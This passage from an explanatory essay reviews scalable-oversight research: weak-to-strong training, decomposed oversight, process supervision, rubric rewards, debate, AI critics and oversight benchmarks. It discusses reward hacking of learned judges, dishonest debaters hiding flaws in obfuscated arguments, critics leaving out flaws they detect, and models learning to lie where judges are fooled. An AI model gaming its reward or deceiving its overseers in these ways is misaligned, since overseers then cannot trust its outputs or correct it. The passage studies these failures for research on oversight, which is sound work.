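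The experiment that put the supervisor's answer in the question shows how bad the result could be if the model predicted the supervisor's answers perfectly. Real models would fall somewhere between that and the ordinary experiments, and nobody knows where. Human labels also contain errors from carelessness and disagreement between raters, which behave more like random errors and should partly cancel out. Burns and colleagues suggest testing this directly by having people with much less knowledge, such as eight-year-olds, supervise today's strongest models and seeing whether the results look similar.

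The other difference is that the pretraining text may have included the tasks, along with good answers written by people. A model would have learned superhuman abilities some other way, perhaps by reinforcement learning, and they might be harder to bring out because the model has never read examples of them.

The image experiment with AlexNet as the supervisor is the best evidence against this concern, because its students had learned only from unlabelled pictures. One student closed about 40% of the gap. Another, with less room to improve, closed 58%, reaching 60.7% accuracy against a ceiling of 63.7%. Weak labels can therefore elicit knowledge that pretraining never expressed as answers. But the experiment does not address the worry about prediction. Pretraining gave the students no experience of AlexNet's mistakes, and the researchers trained only a linear classifier on top of fixed features,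 which limited how closely the students could copy those mistakes.

The concern about pretraining is harder to dismiss for language models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, the Qwen models were robust to wrong rewards only in subjects that their pretraining had covered well.

### Reliable labels on easy cases only

A developer could avoid copied mistakes by having the supervisor label only the cases she can judge reliably. The student then has to extend what it learns to harder cases. The labels contain few errors to imitate, but they also give no direct information about the hard cases, so the student may learn a rule that works only on easy ones.

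Training on easy questions works well when the test questions are moderately harder. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) compares three versions of a language model on hard test questions: one without supervision, one trained on easy questions and one trained on hard questions. If they scored 60%, 76% and 80%, for example, training on easy questions would have recovered 16 of the 20 points gained by training on hard ones, or 80%. In the experiments, the figure was between 70% and 100%. It isn't comparable with PGR, which starts from the score of a weaker supervisor. When labels for hard questions were noisier or more expensive, training on easy questions could give better results than training on hard ones, even on hard test questions.

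But the benefit may decline once the test questions are much harder than the training questions. Burns and colleagues saw something similar in chess, where puzzles are rated for difficulty based on how people do on them. They trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles, with maximum ratings that varied between 800 and 1,300. The models improved on the puzzles overall, and often on those rated 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2,000 and above, they did about as well as the same models without any puzzle training, or slightly worse. On the language tasks, with correct labels and the same number of examples, models were generally more accurate when their training included harder examples, though large models trained only on easy ones often did well too. Sun and colleagues also had mixed results with step-level judges trained on easier mathematics problems. The judges helped to choose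 among solutions to harder problems but added little when used to train the model that wrote the solutions.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* acknowledges that its tests cover only questions people can label reliably, and that the models may have memorised some of the answers in pretraining.

The method also depends on the supervisor knowing which cases are easy. Different measures of difficulty disagree about which questions are hardest, and a person who has a misconception about a question can mistake it for an easy one. A reviewer of the Bun rewrite who did not know how the new language treats debugging checks would have put the line with the lost instruction among the easy cases and labelled it as correct.

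## When a hard task can be split into judgeable parts

Decomposed oversight splits a hard question into smaller ones for a reviewer, who then makes fewer mistakes for the student model to copy. But correct answers to the smaller questions are useful only if together they answer the original question, and nobody knows how many real tasks can be split that way.

### Summarising a book from summaries of its parts

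An early test with human feedback came from OpenAI. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, while the people giving feedback read only short texts. The procedure builds a tree of summaries:

1. A fixed program cuts the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each, and the model summarises each passage.
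2. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises the result.
3. The program goes on joining summaries, up to eight at a time, until a single one covers the whole book.

The model also receives summaries of earlier parts of the book. Labellers first wrote example summaries and then compared pairs of summaries written by the model. Their comparisons were used to train a reward model, as in ordinary RLHF. A labeller needed over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

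For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. On average, the best model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level of the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate on the way up. Their labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the bottom level, that text consisted of other summaries, so labellers could not see errors already in it. The researchers would have preferred labellers to judge each summary against the book itself, using the lower-level summaries to help, which would have been closer to recursive reward modelling. They didn't do this because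 GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once and the labelling would have been harder. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well that method would have worked.

Other losses came from splitting the book. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand in a dance, and the model, which had too little context, reported a marriage proposal. Summaries of separate parts may also omit a clue that looks trivial until the end of a mystery novel, or a growing resentment shown through details that are each too small for a chapter summary. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned his presidency. A labeller could reasonably approve each small summary even if the final account of the book was poor.

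All six non-fiction books in the test ranked in the top eleven by average rating. Six books is a small sample, but the result fits the idea that splitting a task works better when its parts depend less on one another.

More feedback at the higher levels did not solve the problem. Models trained only on the first branch of the tree did about as well as models trained on all of it, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues could not explain the decline or rule out a bug. They did find that labellers agreed with each other less when working from incoherent summaries, so feedback became less reliable where errors had already built up. Current models can read a whole novel at once, which removes one reason for splitting the task, but a person still needs 12 hours to read one.

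### How mistakes in the parts add up

Suppose a code change can be split into 20 parts and is sound exactly when every part is sound. If a judge is right about each part 98% of the time and her mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 verdicts are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

Taking the majority verdict of three such judges on each part helps a great deal, but only if they make different mistakes. In the third row of the table, half of each judge's errors are shared by the other two.

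| Judges for each part | Chance that the verdict on one part is right | Chance that all 20 verdicts are right |
|---|---|---|
| One | 98% | 67% |
| Three, with independent errors | 99.9% | 98% |
| Three, sharing half of their errors | 99.0% | 81% |
| Three, sharing all of their errors | 98% | 67% |

If judges shared half of their errors, adding more judges could not raise the last figure above 82%. Goel and colleagues found that leading models increasingly make the same mistakes, which suggests that a panel of AI judges would be some way from independent.

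Catching a single flaw is easier, because the judge only has to be right about the faulty part, which happens 98% of the time whatever she concludes about the other 19. But she also wrongly flags at least one part in 33% of sound changes. A second, independent look at the flagged parts removes most of these false alarms, so that sound changes pass 99% of the time, and she still catches a single fault 96% of the time. This adds little work, since a sound change has on average only 0.4 flagged parts.

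These figures assume that every fault is inside one of the parts. If one function returns a length in metres and another treats it as feet, but each is correct on its own, a judge could correctly approve all 20 functions separately and still miss the mismatch.

### Feedback on steps and feedback on results

Mathematics is convenient for comparing process and outcome supervision because solutions come in steps and a program can check the final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on grade-school problems with a 70-billion-parameter model. To create the process labels, people read 1,560 of the model's solutions alongside a reference solution and marked the first major mistake in each.

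The two kinds of feedback produced similar final-answer error rates. Without reward models, the rate was 23.5% for a model trained on final-answer correctness and 22.3% for one trained to imitate human step-by-step solutions. With reward models, the rates were 16.6% and 14.8%.

The models differed more in their reasoning. Uesato and colleagues counted how many solutions with the right final answer contained a wrong step. The share was 12.4% for the best model trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers and 3.8% for the model that relied most on step-level feedback. Checking only the answer had rewarded some bad reasoning. On a task without an answer key, a supervisor would depend on sound reasoning.

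Judging steps was difficult, and raters disagreed about which ones were wrong. The 12.4% is an average across raters. It falls to 2.1% if a step counts as wrong only when both raters say so, and rises to 22.8% if one rater is enough. If people disagree this much about grade-school arithmetic, assuming 98% accuracy on each part of a harder task may be optimistic.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right. Its scores for individual steps agreed more closely with human step labels than with the labels it was trained on. Reinforcement learning against this reward model reduced the share of correct answers reached through a wrong step to 5.5%, without training on step labels. The researchers warn that the effect may be specific to this dataset. The effect resembles weak-to-strong generalisation, because the reward model learned something closer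 to sound reasoning than its labels recorded.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) helps to separate the effect of judging smaller pieces from the effect of having a better judge. The researchers used a large reward model in place of a human labeller to label either every step of a solution or only the whole solution, then trained new reward models on one set of labels or the other. The models trained on step labels did significantly better at every amount of data. Since the same judge supplied both sets, the improvement came from labelling each step. This makes sense, because the label "wrong" on a whole 20-step solution doesn't show which step contains the mistake.

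In the same experiment, training on the large model's labels for whole solutions worked better than training on final-answer checks, which count solutions as correct even when they reach the right answer by luck. The researchers say it is unclear which is the fairer baseline for outcome supervision, but they prefer the large model's labels because they think the mathematics dataset exaggerates the problem of lucky answers.

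### Why DeepSeek gave up step-level reward models

These results did not make step-level reward models the standard way to train reasoning. The Chinese developer DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero with fixed rules that checked its final answers and their format. *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's 2025 report, also records an early attempt to use step-level reward models. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how several research projects developed, gives DeepSeek's reasons for dropping them:

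- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.
- Using a model to judge the steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model in training finds ways to score highly without reasoning better. The judge also needs retraining.

The difficulties with defining and judging steps are serious for decomposed oversight, because it needs identifiable parts that someone can assess. Reward hacking is a problem for any learned judge, including one that scores whole answers, and DeepSeek avoided learned whole-answer judges too when training R1-Zero.

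DeepSeek did not need learned judges for its mathematics and coding problems because a program could check the answers. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it later added reward models trained on preferences to judge helpfulness and safety, which a program could not check. DeepSeek's experience is therefore good evidence about training on checkable problems, but weaker evidence about the tasks for which people proposed decomposed oversight.

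Rewarding only results also made the model's reasoning harder to follow. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero's output as hard to read and prone to mixing languages. The developers then trained R1 on readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. A person who wanted to judge the steps would probably accept the lower performance.

Researchers were still divided over step-level reward models in 2026. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using them as the main reward, because the model being trained learns to exploit their quirks. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that they typically fail on mathematics harder than the standard benchmarks, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step.

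One response is to replace the learned judge with a program. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), each operation declares its input and output types, and an automatic check tests every step against them. A model can't pass this check by sounding persuasive, but the check covers only the declared types. An operation that should return a price may return the wrong amount and still pass because the output is a number.

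The paper also notes that when agents take actions in the world, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. Researchers therefore estimate this from the final outcome, so the label for each step adds little information beyond the outcome itself.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets step judgements from outcome labels by rewarding a model only for correctly predicting whether a whole solution is right. The model reasons about the steps before it predicts, and its judgement of steps improves as a by-product, much as in Uesato and colleagues' experiment. *BioPRM* (2026) trains a model to judge each step of a biology protocol and, separately, the whole protocol, which makes sense if correct steps can still produce a bad experiment.

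### Scoring against a rubric

Rubric-based rewards split an evaluation by quality instead of by step. An expert or a model writes a list of criteria for a task, and another model judges whether a response meets each one. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Grading with a rubric suits open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where there is no single correct answer but people can say what a good response should contain. Suppose a rubric gives three points for identifying the likely cause of a symptom, three for safe treatment, one for clear language and five for saying when to seek emergency care. An answer that does everything except give the emergency warning scores 7/12, or 58%. The same answer would score 7/7 if the person who wrote the rubric had also forgotten the warning.

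More accurate judgements would not solve this problem, because it can occur even when the judging model applies both rubrics perfectly. An answer with a serious failure can also get a high weighted total by meeting enough minor criteria. If the rubric had 20 more one-point criteria for style and background information, an answer without the warning could score 27/32, or 84%.

*Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes a reward model that can detect omissions in doctors' notes. It scores each statement in a note, then separately scores whether the section on each medical problem is complete. In one example, the plan for a neck strain leaves out an MRI scan and receives a completeness score of 0.11 out of 1. Scoring only the statements would have missed this, because a missing statement has no score. But a reward model must first learn what complete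 work includes, and on an unfamiliar task there may be nobody who can teach it.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest model might choose a split that makes its mistake harder to find. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of a judge. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find, which is known as the *obfuscated-arguments problem*.

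Barnes and Christiano illustrate this problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and splits the claim into "none below X" and "none above X". At least one part must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which part is false could also factor the number. The debater can keep dividing the range, and the opponent still has to guess. The opponent can offer a proof that the quick test works, but the dishonest debater can reply that this proof also has an error somewhere.

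Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would succeed, since an honest debater could probably explain why the test's proof is easier to check than the factoring claim. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had studied. To construct one, a debater picks a plausible sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, and repeats the process. After ten sub-claims in defence of a wrong answer, about five are false, and the debater doesn't need to know which.

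Honest arguments can look very similar to dishonest ones. They too may be long and depend on every step, so an opponent can always say there is probably a mistake somewhere. In some of the honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

If one step in a 1,000-step argument is fatally flawed, checking 20 steps at random will find it only 2% of the time. Writing out every step for inspection may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a short computation by an AI can have a human-readable version too long for the AI to produce. A judge can therefore trust an argument only if it is short enough to check almost completely, or if its conclusion would hold despite a few mistakes.

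Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. Long experience may justify an expert in being 90% confident, even if the expert can't give a layperson an equally convincing step-by-step argument. The same limit applies to iterated amplification. For decisions like these, they suggest looking for ways to trust what models learn from data. This would bring back the reliance on generalisation that decomposed oversight was supposed to avoid.

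### Estimating where the flaw might be

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) make the opponent's task easier by having it estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

1. The *prover* answers a question and splits its argument into sub-claims.
2. The *estimator* gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
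3. The prover picks a sub-claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and splits that sub-claim in turn.
4. This continues until a person can judge the remaining claim directly.

At each level, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the parts. The prover gains points in proportion to the difference if it predicted the direction correctly, and loses points if it did not. The last comparison is between the estimator's probability and the person's verdict.

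Suppose a dishonest prover offers 100 sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true, but also reports that exactly one is false, so the conclusion fails. The prover then challenges one of the 99% estimates as too low. Because it can't locate the false sub-claim either, it gains 0.01 points 99 times out of 100 and loses 0.99 points the other time, for an average of zero.

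But an estimator could make the same objection to an honest argument in which all 100 sub-claims are true. The honest prover would gain only 0.01 points by challenging one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be *stable*. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then:

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A small ρ means that slight doubts about the parts cause only slight doubt about the whole. In Li and colleagues' example, two thirds of studies support a claim about what most studies find. Here ρ is 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100, because a 1% doubt about each step is enough to make the proof certain to fail.

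The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels. With three levels, a ρ of 4 gives 64 and a ρ of 100 gives a million. The proof also works only for splits into a few sub-claims at a time, because its bound on the estimator's computation grows roughly eightfold with each additional sub-claim.

Besides stability, the guarantee assumes that an honest prover can correctly answer every sub-claim that might come up. If both assumptions hold and training reaches the right equilibrium, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly. The guarantee applies to the average over questions, so the judge may still be wrong in a particular debate.

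If an argument is unstable, the estimator can still defeat a dishonest prover, but an honest prover may lose too. The protocol therefore rejects both fragile true arguments and obfuscated false ones, which leaves Barnes and Christiano's original problem of telling them apart unsolved. Rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting a false one, but it could be a serious drawback, because claims such as "no function has a security hole" are fragile too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest supporting claims about code with many overlapping tests, so that no single result is decisive, and perhaps leaving mathematical claims to machine-checked proofs.

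The theory also does not yet provide a training method. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists by describing how to build one, but each step needs the correct answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. Whether ordinary training would find such an estimator is an open question, and the paper reports no experiments. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem.

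### Training the strong model to do the splitting

In the book experiment a fixed program divided the task, and in iterated amplification a person does. Mai and colleagues doubt that people can keep dividing tasks as the tasks become more complex, so their 2025 proposal trains a very capable planner to divide them. Under this proposal, developers regularly use human feedback to retrain the human-level model that judges the parts, so that it keeps up with changes in what people value.

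They present this as an advantage over recursive reward modelling, which they say removes people after the first round. That doesn't quite match Leike and colleagues' description of their method, in which the user can give feedback at any level, though her share of the work shrinks.

A model may be able to learn to plan. Mai and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, which learned to plan and correct itself from rewards for its results. But a way of splitting a problem that helps a strong model solve it may not help a weaker model judge the solution.

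The proposed reward could also encourage bad splits because it adds up the scores for the parts. A planner that cuts a task into ten trivial parts scoring 0.9 each gets 9 points, while one that cuts it into three substantial parts scoring 0.8 each gets 2.4. The planner would score higher by making the parts trivial and moving the difficult decisions into how they fit together, which nobody judges. The reward doesn't enforce Mai and colleagues' advice to keep the parts close to the limit of human understanding. Averaging the scores would remove the incentive to make many parts, but the planner would still benefit from making them easy.

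Mai and colleagues argue that judging the parts makes cheating harder, because a bad solution would have to pass several separate checks. But in their restaurant example, the version that books a table everywhere would pass every check. The planner also has no opponent who could object to a misleading split, unlike a prover in a debate.

Wu and colleagues' results are the closest evidence on whether good parts make a good whole, and they are not encouraging. Labellers gave feedback on how the model combined its summaries, but the finished summaries still scored lower than the ones they were made from. Mai and colleagues would train their planner without that feedback. They propose to measure the loss in quality with sandwiching experiments on risky professional tasks, where non-experts give feedback only on the parts.

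## Whether AI assistance makes the judge more accurate

Even when a task is split well, some parts will be too hard for a person to judge alone. Recursive reward modelling gives her an AI helper for those parts, but this works only if the helper makes her verdicts more accurate. If its comments are merely plausible, the training labels will be no better than before, though she may feel more confident in them.

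### Critics that find more flaws

The simplest helper is a *critic*, a model trained to point out flaws in an answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early critic, trained at OpenAI to imitate critiques written by people. Labellers read short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and listed every flaw they could find. Those who also saw eight critiques from the model listed about 50% more flaws.

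To check whether the assisted labellers' lists were longer only because they had accepted bad suggestions, the researchers asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Assisted labellers found the flaw 45% of the time, and unassisted labellers 27%. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted labellers' comments to be valid, against 73% of the unassisted labellers' comments, so the extra comments were about as good as the rest.

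*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied computer code and used a stronger model. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4-class critic, by RLHF. The descriptions made the critiques easier to rate, because a rater could check whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug.

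CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who took a median of about fifty minutes per example. It also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors who edited its critiques were about as thorough as the model and made fewer false claims. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the model's search to produce longer lists of problems, which caught more bugs but added more false alarms. They did not know which balance between bugs caught and false alarms would produce the best training data.

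They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a similarly lower rating only 6% of the time. The comparison is uneven because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, though flagging answers to recheck is part of what the critic is meant to do.

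### From better critiques to better verdicts

A reward model learns from the judge's verdicts, but the evidence that critics improved them was much weaker. Saunders and colleagues first asked labellers to choose between two answers. They treated the combined choice of five unaided people as correct and tested whether critiques brought a single labeller closer to it. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, but the model's critiques produced only a small one that could have been due to chance. They dropped this design because it needed far more labelling to show an effect. They switched to counting flaws, where they expected the effect of assistance to be easiest to measure.

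Leike described a more direct test in his July 2024 talk. The researchers used coding problems with automatic tests, so they knew which of a model's solutions passed. People then tried to tell passing solutions from failing ones without running the code or writing tests. Those who had the critic did better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Leike called the result a "resounding 'maybe'". He hoped a stronger critic would show a clearer effect. He also cautioned that CriticGPT's success at finding bugs was shown on the same kind of inserted bugs it had trained on.

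A critic can help a judge catch more faults without making her more accurate. Suppose that half of a set of solutions are faulty, and that a judge with a critic rejects everything it flags:

| | Faulty solutions she rejects | Correct solutions she accepts | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Judge with a critic | 80% | 60% | 70% |

If only 10% of solutions contained a bug, the critic would lower the judge's accuracy from 86% to 62%, yet it would look very successful on a test where every solution had one.

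She could avoid this by dismissing the false alarms, but that may be difficult. To dismiss an invented bug, she has to make sure the code handles the case properly, which is closer to certifying the code than to confirming a flaw. When she compares two answers, a critic could also mislead her with only true claims, for example by listing three small flaws in the better answer and one serious flaw in the worse one.

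Critics may also leave out flaws they can detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell flawed summaries from sound ones with how well they could explain the flaws to a person. The models were better at telling the summaries apart, and the gap did not clearly narrow in larger models. The researchers concluded that the models probably had relevant knowledge that did not appear in their critiques.

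McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed, but did not test, that catching more bugs would lead to better-trained models. They say it might not, because a critic can remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones, which are the kind of error that students copy most readily. They also describe critique as only the first step of recursive reward modelling and do not know whether it would work for the later steps.

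Leike's talk included one experiment in which people did become more accurate, because training changed the answers they were judging. One model learned to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a way that convinced a small verifier model. Another learned to write convincing wrong solutions, and the verifier learned to tell the two apart. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution judged more accurately and more quickly. When the researchers trained a solver only to get the right answer, people became worse at judging its work. But the solver trained to convince the verifier performed well below what the model could do, and the training needed an answer key.

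### Critiques of critiques

When a critique is itself hard to judge, a second critic could review it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether each further level makes the final judge's work easier. Their procedure has four levels:

1. **Response.** Someone answers a multiple-choice question and shows the working.
2. **Critique.** Someone else compares two responses and gives an answer to the question.
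3. **Critique of a critique.** A third person reads the two responses and two critiques of them, then gives an answer.
4. **Third-order critique.** A fourth person also reads two critiques of the critiques before answering.

Since every level ends with an answer to the original question, the researchers could compare accuracy across levels. In the first experiment, 32 graduates did all the work on questions from Chinese examinations. Accuracy rose with each level on all five sets of 64 questions. Wen and colleagues took two of the sets to the fourth level:

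| Level | English: accuracy | English: minutes | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 49.1% | 18.4 | 66.3% | 14.6 |
| Critique | 58.1% | 17.0 | 82.5% | 14.6 |
| Critique of a critique | 60.9% | 15.8 | 90.6% | 15.5 |
| Third-order critique | 67.2% | 14.2 | 93.8% | 14.1 |

The times cover only the last person's work. A third-order critique also needs two responses, two critiques and two critiques of critiques, so it takes the work of seven people. Majority votes among seven people answering independently scored 57.0% in English and 85.9% in mathematics, so the benefit of the extra levels came from more than having extra opinions. But the best majority votes at the lower levels of critique reached 63.3% and 91.2%, only about two or three questions out of 64 behind third-order critique.

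In the second experiment, Qwen2.5 models wrote everything except the final judgement, on tests where the models did better than the people. The table shows the human judge's accuracy, followed in brackets by the accuracy of the model outputs at the level the judge was reviewing.

| Test and model size | Judge alone | Judge reviews responses | Judge reviews critiques | Judge reviews critiques of critiques |
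|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 43.8% | 53.1% (46.1%) | 56.3% (47.7%) | 54.7% (50.8%) |
| Mathematics, 72 billion | 43.8% | 68.8% (63.3%) | 70.3% (61.7%) | 65.6% (64.1%) |
| English, 7 billion | 34.4% | 59.4% (52.3%) | 67.2% (61.7%) | 64.1% (64.8%) |
| English, 72 billion | 34.4% | 67.2% (65.6%) | 64.1% (65.6%) | 71.9% (68.0%) |

The judges' accuracy improved most when they went from seeing none of the model's responses to seeing some. They were more accurate than the outputs they were reviewing in ten of the twelve cases, which is encouraging. The deepest level did not clearly help, since accuracy fell in three of the four rows between the last two columns. If each set again had 64 questions, as the percentages suggest, these changes amount to between one and five questions each, so chance could explain them in either direction.

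The selection of questions also limits the result. Wen and colleagues removed every question that a model always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly, so they did not test the judges on the model's consistent errors, where a developer most needs oversight.

When models also did the final judging, critiques at any level mostly did not improve on the first responses. On harder questions, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen critic was right 98% of the time when both responses were right, 56% when one was, and 1% when neither was. At the deepest level, the figures were 99%, 52% and 1%. The extra levels did not make the critic better at choosing between a right input and a wrong one, and it almost never found the right answer when both inputs were wrong.

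### Weak judges of strong debaters

Debate gives the judge two opposing helpers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares debate with two alternatives on nine sets of two-answer questions. In *consultancy*, the judge questions a single model that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. In direct answering, the judge gets no help. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants, and the judges were either weaker models or another copy of Gemini Pro 1.5.

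Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all types of task. Kenton and colleagues point out that this is a weak comparison, because a consultancy judge hears only one side, and half the time it is the wrong one. How debate compared with direct answering depended on whether the judge lacked information or ability. On some tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see, and a tool confirmed that their quotations were genuine. On others, the judge had all the text but was usually less capable than the debaters.

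| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering when the judge cannot see the article | Debate compared with direct answering when the judge has all the text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

Debate therefore conveyed information to the judge well, but it did little to make up for the judge's lack of ability. It was still a less effective way to inform the judge than providing the article.

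A person checking a large code change cannot read a million lines, so a debater that shows her the line with the lost instruction from the Bun rewrite gives her information she could not have found herself. She must also understand how the new language treats debugging checks, and Kenton and colleagues' evidence suggests that a debate might not help her much with that.

More rounds of debate did not significantly change the judge's accuracy, and asking the judge to reason before answering either made no difference or reduced it. More persuasive debaters made the judge slightly more accurate. The researchers had not trained any of the models to debate or judge debates, and they suspect that some training would help the judges. Elasky and colleagues later got more encouraging results using a critic on abstract puzzles.

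Kenton and colleagues also examined cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen. People using AI are often in a similar position, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), because they must decide whether to accept one model's answer. When the judge had all the text, the consultant chose correctly on 84% of questions. The judges sided with it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so training on their verdicts would have rewarded its mistakes. When a second model argued against the first, the judges were slightly less accurate if the first had chosen correctly and much more accurate if it had not.

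### When people trust the helper too much

Human judges may also accept a model's mistakes because they know the model is usually right. In the first study reported in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people each answered four difficult questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They answered each question alone, then again after talking to a language model. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's first answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

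Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but accepting its first answer every time would have given 75%. Each person had one question that the model had got wrong, and people answered 72 of these 192 questions (38%) correctly. Their overall accuracy implies that they answered about 82% of the other questions correctly. That means they got about 100 questions wrong that the model had got right, more than the 72 model errors they avoided.

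In 20 of those 72 successes, the judge contributed little because the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together by asking in different ways. This is real oversight, but it happened too rarely to make up for the correct answers that people rejected.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before their conversation. They were more accurate than the other half when the model had been wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall (73% against 69%). Offering a bonus for good questioning made no significant difference either.

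In the second study, people checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching online, and one group also received research guidance from GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, and the guidance did not help overall. Checking an answer does not remove bias if the judge searches mainly for reasons to believe it.

The researchers also re-examined the data from Bowman and colleagues' trial, in which people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On the exam questions, people were significantly less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. The researchers suggest that some of the gains on these questions may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy requires no skill at judging the model's arguments, and it stops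 helping once the model knows everything the judge does.

### Measuring whether a protocol favours the truth

Deferring to a good model can produce accurate verdicts without any oversight. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) therefore argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure of an oversight method. They found that when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was free to choose which answer to argue for, it chose the correct one on more than 90% of grade-school mathematics problems. A judge who always believed it would be over 90% accurate, but would reward the model equally for lying and for telling the truth.

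Their measure is the *agent score difference*, or ASD:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after a model argues for it, and p(false) is the probability she gives to the false answer after a model argues for it. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. If she believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. If she believes everything, the ASD is log 1 − log 1, or 0. A positive score means that a model in training would get a higher reward by telling the truth.

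The benchmark measures what oversight is meant to achieve more directly than accuracy does, but an average can still hide a problem. If the ASD were 0.5 on 90 questions and −1 on ten others, the average would still be positive, at 0.35, but a model that could recognise those ten questions would learn to lie on them. The method also needs correct answers, and it relies on prompting current models to argue for false ones, which a model that had learned to deceive might do more skilfully.

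In a small demonstration with 100 mathematics problems and one judge model, GPT-4o mini, debate had the highest ASD. Consultancy did worse than a baseline that rewarded a model for agreeing with what the judge already believed. The researchers suggest that the back-and-forth made the judge easier to manipulate. Their stand-in for ordinary RLHF, in which the judge read a single argument and could not reply, did not beat the baseline either.

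### Use in practice

There is little public evidence about whether developers use these methods to train their leading models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) states that there is no documented case of frontier laboratories using such protocols in production, but it makes this claim in one sentence and presents no survey of the laboratories' documents to support it. Even if the claim is correct, a laboratory could be using a method without having disclosed that publicly.

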